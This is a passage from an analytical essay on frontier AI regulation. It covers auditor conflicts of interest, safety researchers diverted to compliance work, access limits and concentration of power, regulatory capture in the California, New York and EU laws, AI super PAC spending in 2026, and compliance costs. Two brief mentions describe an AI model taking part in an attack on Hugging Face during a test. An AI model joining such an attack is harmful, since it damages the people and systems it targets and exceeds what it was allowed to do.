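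Abiri's case against the second premise, that safety rules slow developers down, is less convincing. Most of his examples come from finance, medicines and environmental law. He presents one investor survey as early data on AI regulation, but it was about digital assets. He also concedes that bad rules can be a serious burden. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

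On the third premise, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards soon gives rivals the same dangerous capabilities. This argument is most persuasive for security. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the result of months of work at once, so a rule that makes developers guard those parameters protects a national lead. Incident reports take hardly any development time. The race argument is much stronger against a law that adds weeks to the training of every American model, particularly if Chinese developers can sell theirs without the same work.

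### Safety staff who work for the rulebook

In another of 1a3orn's stories, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. The model has passed the standard safety checks, but it is slightly worse than the last version at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator won't approve it until she fixes that. Congress passed the rules before the discovery that worries her, and nobody has updated them. Her manager tells her to work only on the approval or lose her job.

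A law can increase risk by diverting safety researchers only if it makes them measure something less important than what they would otherwise study, and the company doesn't hire enough people to do both. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers. Each prevents 3 units of harm a year by studying the danger they think most serious, or 1 unit by doing what the law requires. If four of them switch to the required work, the harm prevented falls from 30 units a year to 22. If the company also hires three more researchers to study the dangers they think most serious, the total rises to 31.

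Even a mediocre rule probably makes models safer at a developer with no safety researchers, because the developer must find some to comply. The losses come at careful developers, where compliance takes experts away from more useful work. A company can put more resources into safety, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to safety projects in November 2026, but few people can do the most difficult research.

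Laws that prescribe particular tests risk creating Alice's problem. California instead lets each large developer describe its own methods, so a researcher who finds a new danger can persuade her company to change its framework. New York can update its reporting rules, which partly answers the complaint that laws go out of date.

Legal duties can also change what a company wants from an assessment. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), he adds that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, fears instead that companies that test voluntarily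 may do it for show, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that. Both may be right, because a law can force a company to run a test but can't easily make it want to learn from the result.

### Audits that reassure without making models safer

An audit can make each use of a model safer while encouraging people to rely on it more. Suppose an audit leads a developer to fix faults that cause 5% of a model's accidents. If the certificate then leads hospitals and power companies to use the model 20% more, accidents rise by 14% (0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14). If the audit had removed 30% of accidents, use would have to rise by about 43% to cancel the benefit. An impressive certificate from a weak audit can therefore lead to more accidents than if the same audit had produced no certificate.

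Courts might also put too much trust in an audit. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a proposal by the non-profit Fathom to give developers who obtain certification partial protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, is more cautious. According to the text on GovBuddy, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, but it doesn't settle the case. The state must also say publicly that its standards for verifiers aren't an endorsement of any AI system.

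The bigger worry is that the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. It finds a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Reporting it frankly carries a 60% chance of losing the client, an expected cost of $12 million. If the auditor stays silent and the disaster happens, it loses its licence and a business worth $100 million, so the expected cost of silence is only $1 million.

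Higher fines would do little to change this, because the auditor can't lose more than it owns. If the developer couldn't replace the auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by writing a frank report, and even the small risk of losing its licence would be a reason to write one. The conflict of interest can do harm even if the auditor never lies, because the auditor can still word a warning gently or decide not to pursue a doubtful result. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

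### Rating agencies and the 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. As Scholl describes it, if an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank took it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to inflate its grades would have lost business immediately. The penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the agencies' survival. The government had certified these agencies, as it would license AI verifiers.

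The comparison with credit ratings fits some AI audits better than others. An Illinois auditor reports on whether a developer followed its own framework, which documents and interviews can often settle. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which is a forecast, like a credit rating. Forecasts are hard to prove wrong before a disaster, so a verifier can be lenient for years without anyone noticing. The work of independent verification organisations under SB 813 would also resemble a rating, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill describes them as "super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance.

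Customers may not push AI developers to choose strict verifiers. Scholl points out that the buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire could destroy the buyer's own property. But some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they expect better features and wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

The assessors of Boeing's 737 MAX were even closer to the company, because the Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An outside AI verifier would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but it would still depend on the developer for fees and information.

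The essay *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* draws a different lesson from the MAX, predicting that AI companies will present a new and more dangerous model as a small update to avoid certifying it again. Boeing had sought approval for the MAX as a variant of a 1960s aircraft. A law that requires tests only for "new" models encourages this, so it needs to define "new" by what has changed, such as the model's abilities or the amount of additional training.

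A reader who replied to the essay objected that air travel is highly regulated and, overall, extremely safe. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification can miss a fatal fault, but it doesn't show that passengers would be safer without certification. Regulators were also able to ground the MAX after the second crash and keep American airlines from flying it for about 20 months, but no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

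### Safeguards for auditors

California's new laws remove the most obvious conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, an independent verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. It must be free of the company's control and report changes in its funding every year. The state must create procedures for suspending a verifier, and these must take into account conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

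AB 1405 adds rules for all AI auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* describes a limit in the other direction, under which a company can't hire its auditor for 12 months after the audit. Both laws still let developers choose their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client.

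Other proposals would change who chooses or pays:

- **A common fund.** Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from pooled money. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. It would help most if the fund also chose the evaluator.
- **Random assignment.** A developer couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. But Scholl notes that verifiers would then have less reason to compete by developing better tests, which was the main attraction of having a market in verifiers.
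- **Several evaluators.** More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give multiple groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave each group full editorial control. One evaluator's silence would then be easier to notice.

Each proposal needs competent auditors, and there may not be enough of them yet. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) notes that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against its own rules but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist AI laboratories have the technical knowledge, but many have research relationships with the developers. With only three or four qualified firms, assigning auditors at random would do little to separate them from their clients.

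Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in December 2026 that lawmakers should first settle what an audit measures, Keith reports. His members have an interest in delay, but he is right that an auditor can't give useful assurance against a vague standard. If an audit covers only whether a company followed its paperwork, that limit should appear in the first line of the published summary.

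### Limits on access and the concentration of power

Restricting who can hold a powerful model makes it harder for criminals to get one, but it gives those who keep it a greater advantage. Howard (2023) makes this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a reply to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A law that demands such a guarantee would force developers to keep the full model and offer the public only a controlled service such as ChatGPT.

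People at the developer could still retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else would grow. Governments and rich companies would train their own models, and criminals would try to steal one. Howard fears that people without full access would be unable to compete or defend themselves, and that such a large imbalance of power could lead to violence.

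Much of this concentration can happen without regulation. When Howard wrote, OpenAI was already keeping GPT-4's weights private and selling access through a restricted service. A law would increase the concentration mainly by blocking the alternative, open-weight models. In a story by 1a3orn, a licensing law bans powerful open models, everyone has to buy from a few large companies, and those companies' profits double. The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require a licence or ban publishing a model's weights, so the argument applies to them only weakly.

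Howard argues for open models on the grounds that most people would use them to create and protect, and that defenders would outnumber attackers. The argument depends on how fast each side can act. A company can repair a software flaw within days of an AI finding it, so wide access might help defenders against hackers. Nobody can develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population that quickly, so the argument is much weaker for engineered diseases.

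Howard would instead regulate risky uses, require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers. These measures are sensible where a dangerous plan requires a laboratory or machine that someone can guard. But he claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a law limited to deployed products would not have covered it.

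Regulation could also give governments too much power. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments care little about harm beyond their borders or after the next election, and a great deal about military advantage. He cites their record of holding back civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons. He also warns that interest groups can turn a well-meant law to their own use. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires reviews of projects involving the federal government, but he says it has exemptions for oil and gas and none for solar or wind farms.

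In a reply to Tabarrok, David Mathers pointed out that a government can build military AI whether or not it regulates private companies. He added that slowing commercial research would slow military AI too, since the military draws on the same science. Another reader, tlevin, argued that one bad environmental law proves little about AI regulation unless AI laws are more likely to resemble it than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol.

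A third critic asked why anyone should trust companies instead, if they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners think ahead because the future affects what their property is worth today. A farmer about to retire, for example, won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This reasoning applies to damage to the farm itself but not to chemicals that poison a river downstream. Supporters of frontier regulation worry mostly about the second kind of harm, which falls on people other than the company's owners.

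Supporters of AI regulation disagree about how much power it should give governments. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warned that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people could lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at controlling it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied that regulation often goes wrong but that having none would be even more dangerous. At a minimum, he proposed that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe, so that nobody could develop a very powerful AI in secret. This would not restrict anyone's access to a model, and it would help outsiders notice when a company or government was gaining too much power.

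## Regulatory capture by the leading AI companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's own actions shift regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate, and so produce guardrails that "double as moats". If so, a frontier law could damage competition without making anyone safer. Other critics fear that the companies will get laws too weak to constrain them, or no laws at all.

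### What counts as capture

Companies often influence laws without capturing them. Suppose a bill gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident, and a developer tells the bill's sponsor that reports written that fast would be useless. That is ordinary lobbying, and if the sponsor asks independent experts, finds that the developer is right and extends the deadline to 72 hours, the law improves. It would be capture if the developer got the sponsor to drop the reporting requirement because the reports would embarrass the developer.

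A law can also favour large firms without anyone having planned it. A compulsory $1 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but costs a company with $20 million in revenue 5%.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known statement of capture theory, treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply in return for votes and money. Suppose a rule raises the profits of five companies by $20 million each and costs 100 million consumers $1 each. The companies can all afford lobbyists, while consumers have little reason to fight over a dollar. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

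Another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers backed them because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI regulation, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger is a developer that expects the rules to hurt its rivals. This explains how a bad law can attract sincere supporters, but a law that bootleggers support isn't necessarily bad. A Sunday ban might reduce drunkenness even while bootleggers profit from it.

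Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars made the accusation too easily. They ask an accuser to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute,
- that the policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and
- that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and plausibly caused it.

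They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a completely new one, from weak capture, which only reduces the regulation's benefits. Proving that a law has been captured therefore doesn't prove that it is worse than no law. Suppose a law would prevent 10 units of harm a year at a cost of 2. If lobbyists cut the harm prevented to 4, the law still has a net benefit of 2 units a year, so the capture is weak. If they change the law so that it prevents 1 unit and costs 3, the public would be better off without it, so the capture is strong.

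### Strict rules for rivals, weak rules for everyone

A developer could seek strict rules that its rivals can't afford to comply with, such as a licence that takes a year to get, and the public would mainly lose competition. It could also seek rules so weak that its own business hardly changes, in which case the public would mainly lose safety. Critics sometimes accuse the same law of both, but both accusations can't be true of the same clause.

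Experts seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones, although public debate has concentrated on strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and foundations, most of them American. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none.

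Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two were doubtful. One said that AI companies weren't trying to create regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet a commercial success. Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation has made that reason out of date. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs. This still makes sense at the frontier, where a $10 million compliance bill would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. The argument is weaker for a small company that adapts someone else's model, if a badly drafted law covers it too.

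A former congressional staffer described a different motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because compliance then costs it little and its competitors have to catch up. The public can benefit from such a law if the company's existing practice is good.

### How companies gain influence

Wei and colleagues gave their interviewees a list of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Some of the results were:

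| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which problems and solutions lawmakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet and lobby officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill and fame | 7 |
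| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Agenda-setting doesn't require companies to ask for favours. Interviewees gave the example of companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. They also mentioned companies' own safety policies, which give legislators a ready-made design. The frameworks that California now requires resemble the one Anthropic first published in 2023. Legislators may have copied that design because it was good or because it was the most detailed one available, and the resemblance alone doesn't show which.

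The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it worked. Wei and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had. In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington.

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, uses news reports instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, who presented it at a conference in June 2026, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 of the articles from a collection on the subject that researchers had shared. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.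 The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

How the researchers chose the articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The categories also leave a lot of room for judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

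The list of mechanisms is also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It includes private meetings, exaggerated claims about technology, and breaking copyright or privacy law, although a company that ignores a copyright law hasn't changed it. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, though they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The study is a useful list of things to look for, but the count of 249 can't show that companies captured any particular law.

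### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

AI companies helped weaken California's SB 1047. The bill's critics included OpenAI, Anthropic, the California Chamber of Commerce and Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. They argued that it focused too much on catastrophes and could hurt small open-source developers. In response, legislators replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he had worked with Anthropic and others to improve it.

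Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, and the technology industry campaigned heavily against it (MultiState, *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, explaining that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

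The amendments meet the third part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since companies asked for changes and got them. It is harder to say whether the changes harmed the public. Narrowing the attorney general's powers probably made the bill less effective, but there is a reasonable case against threatening engineers with criminal charges over a new kind of safety plan. The claim that lobbying caused the veto remains a suspicion. People with no stake in the industry shared Newsom's stated objection to the bill.

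After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53. It dropped SB 1047's yearly outside audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, while OpenAI argued for national rules in place of state ones. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener says SB 53 turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field".

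That is close to the former staffer's description of a company that wants its own practices made compulsory, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that description well. But if SB 53 is a case of regulatory capture, it is a weak one. Developers were free to abandon their voluntary commitments, and the law added penalties and incident reports. A critic could fairly call it worse than SB 1047 would have been. To show that it is worse than no law, the critic would need evidence that its drawbacks outweigh the benefits of publication, and the companies' role in writing it doesn't show that.

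### The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's, and the governor, Kathy Hochul, then proposed to replace its whole text with a near copy of SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto it otherwise. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, won back part of what she wanted to remove. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describe the changes:

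| | The legislature's bill | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on training compute | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Ban on release | No ban | No ban |
| Reason to report an incident | Evidence of an increased risk of harm | The incident has definitely happened | Reasonable belief that it has happened |
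| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |

Most of these changes served the industry. The highest fines in the final law are a tenth of those in the legislature's bill, and the revenue test spares well-funded start-ups that earn little. Hochul's proposal also left out a provision on companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had wanted that provision to cover firms such as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

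Removing the ban on release probably mattered less than it seems. The ban applied to models that the developer itself judged unreasonably dangerous, and a company that intended to release a model would have had a strong incentive to judge it safe.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that industry caused the shift. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the same firm and from OpenAI's president, began advertising against Bores the week Hochul proposed her rewrite. One person who had read her changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". The New York State Senate's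 *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) refers to millions in lobbying by large technology firms, but that is the sponsors' own statement.

Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. Bores, who supported the bill, had also recently held a fund-raiser that brought Hochul's campaign $250,000. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than the local industry's lobbying group, Tech:NYC, had asked for. This weakens the case that lobbyists dictated the text, though other companies may have wanted more than Tech:NYC did.

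Hochul could also have accepted the lobbyists' main argument, that states should have the same rules so that companies can rely on them, on its merits. The evidence shows that the industry lobbied for a shift in its favor and that the shift happened, but not that the lobbying caused it.

### SB 813 and the European rules

OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations. An earlier version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, so a suspicious reader could see the companies' support as an attempt to gain legal protection. The law that Newsom signed does not contain that defence, which would have helped the companies most. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary.

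In Europe, the amount of lobbying is clearer than its effect. Wei and colleagues cite a count that found companies had 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Two of their interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined Mistral, a French AI start-up, and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from the AI Act. Another interviewee described attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its computing threshold.

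The industry got only part of this. The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the rules on general-purpose models survived. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each draft of the Code of Practice was weaker than the last, until protecting human rights became optional. Companies took part in the drafting, so their influence is a plausible cause of the weakening. But Meta refused to sign the finished Code, which suggests that the industry didn't get everything it wanted.

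### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who writes the laws, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

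The link between a company and a network is looser than headlines suggest. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive personally gave the network $1 million. Brockman also gave as an individual. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that he backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

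Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Sledge found that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. If those candidates already had an 85% chance of winning on average, about 41 of the 48 would have won without its help.

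The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the race is poor evidence that money bought a vote against regulation, because the side supporting him spent more and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

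Other results were just as awkward for the donors. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

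Public First also helped legislators who had already written AI laws. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and he won. A critic could call this a reward for SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. But Wiener had also written the stricter SB 1047, which Anthropic was criticising at the time. Donors often choose politicians who already agree with them, and outsiders can't tell such a gift from one that changes a politician's mind.

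The industry therefore acted on a large scale in the midterms, but this had not yet changed any federal policy. The suspected benefits are access to the winners and a warning to other legislators that writing an AI law may bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

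### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The most prominent accusation of capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. Replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

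Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a public statement a week later. He said the company preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress hadn't acted. He pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among its most important customers, so it would gain nothing by hurting them.

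Amodei's argument is stronger than his critics' on start-ups, because SB 53's main duties reach only a handful of large companies, including Anthropic. His reply is less complete on Anthropic's large rivals. A law that requires published safety frameworks adds little work for a company that already has one, and more for a competitor that has neglected safety. Anthropic could gain from that difference, and the public could also gain if the competitor becomes safer.

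Sacks pointed to a motive and some industry action, but he didn't show that a law had moved away from the public interest, as the second part of Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. His claim about fear is also difficult to test, because a company that sincerely expected a catastrophe would say much the same things as one that only pretended to. Actions that hurt a company's business would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 is one example, though its shares rose on the news.

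Accusations of capture can be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies with an interest in avoiding rules are sincere when they make such accusations, citing Andreessen Horowitz as one example. An accusation can still be true when the accuser stands to benefit from it, so the same three questions apply to it as to the law.

### When incumbents support a law

When the leading AI companies support a bill, how strongly that suggests capture depends on how often they also support good bills. Many critics infer from support alone that a law serves the companies at the public's expense. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI bills are captured, and that large developers back 24 of those 30. If they also back 35 of the 70 sound bills, then 24 of the 59 bills they back are captured, so their support raises the probability of capture only from 30% to 41%. If they back just 7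 of the sound bills, the probability rises to 77% (24 of 31).

Companies have good reasons to back sound bills. A binding rule can free them from a race that none of them wants, and Laufer and colleagues showed in theory that some minimum safety standards raise both safety and profits. Some experts in Wei's study also believed that certain companies sincerely want to protect the public.

Inferring capture from company support is also difficult in practice because the leading companies often disagree. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which would suggest that the law was captured, while OpenAI argued against state rules, which would suggest that it was not. Companies' public positions also don't always match their private ones. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private, and trade associations generally lobby against it on their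 members' behalf.

Changes to a bill's text are better evidence of regulatory capture than a company's endorsement is. If a company supports a bill only after the sponsor has removed a duty, a critic can ask whether the public needed that duty. Capture is a weak explanation for the company's support if the bill imposes new costs on it and no special burden on smaller rivals.

### No law as an industry victory

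A company that wants no regulation wins whenever a bill fails, and it doesn't need a majority. Suppose a bill has to clear a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with an 80% chance at each stage. Its overall chance of passing is 41%. An opponent who halves the chance at one stage cuts that to 20%, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to 51%.

The real Senate gives opponents a further advantage, because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won 56 seats in November 2026, so even a united party would need four more votes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes. A network can therefore lose most of its expensive races and still see the bills it opposes fail.

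Blocking a bill leaves less evidence than getting it rewritten. Anyone can compare the several versions of New York's bill, but a bill that dies because a committee chair never schedules a hearing has no later version, and the chair may never have to give a reason. Studies of captured laws will therefore miss such cases and overstate the share of capture that consists of bad rules.

The failure of a bill isn't proof of capture either. Legislators may reject it because it is badly written, they want more evidence, or they share Abbott's view that general law is enough. Anyone alleging capture still has to show that the public needed the law and that industry stopped it. But critics who reject AI regulation because companies might capture it should be equally suspicious of leaving the law as it is, since many of the same companies are spending money to keep it that way.

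### Safeguards and their limits

Most proposed safeguards try to make officials less dependent on the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and earlier access for people outside the industry to the drafting of laws. One interviewee said the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

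Safeguards against regulatory capture have drawbacks. Strict limits on moving between government and industry reduce conflicts of interest, but they also make it harder to recruit regulators who know the technology, because the people who understand frontier models best often work for AI companies or may want to. Public consultation lets more people speak, but it takes time, and the companies can afford to write more submissions than anyone else.

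Independent funding is difficult because testing frontier models is expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR worked with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that the free access changed METR's findings, but it creates much the same conflict of interest as a fee. A pooled fund for evaluators would need enough money to buy such access.

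Governments could also require officials and companies to disclose their meetings, gifts and political spending. Most of the experts doubted that this would be enough by itself, and one expected disclosing lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. People can also get around disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

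Records of meetings would supply the evidence that most accusations of capture lack. A public log of who contacted Hochul's office in December 2025, and what they asked for, would let anyone compare the lobbyists' requests with her changes line by line. A similar log would be useful at New York's new AI office, which can write rules and so gives companies another place to lobby.

Disclosure rules don't catch influence that comes from admiration or shared assumptions, because a regulator who sincerely comes to share the industry's views has no improper meeting to disclose. Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives came up in seven of the interviews, and many interviewees thought little could be done about it directly. Agencies can still recruit people from more varied backgrounds and warn them about the problem.

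## Compliance costs, size thresholds and smaller developers

A company's compliance cost is what it spends to meet a rule, including staff time and delay. Much of this cost, such as the price of a compulsory audit, hardly depends on the company's size. Writing a safety framework takes about as long for a company with ten thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year, and each would otherwise keep 20% of its revenue as profit.

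| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 125% |
| $500 million | 1% | 5% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The smallest company now loses money. It would have to raise its prices by a quarter to recover the cost, while the largest could recover it with an increase too small for customers to notice. Legislators can avoid this by keeping the cost low or exempting small firms.

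### What frontier rules cost

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, gives the most detailed estimate for general-purpose models. It priced a European Parliament draft that The Future Society considered the heaviest version then under negotiation. The estimate covers extra internal tests, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. These cost about €820,000, or 1.34% of the total investment, for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and about €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for one trained with 10^26. The larger model requires 33 times the investment but only about 70% more spending on compliance, so the smaller model's compliance costs are 19 times as large a share of its investment. Even so, a cost of 1.34% is unlikely to stop a project that has already raised €61 million.

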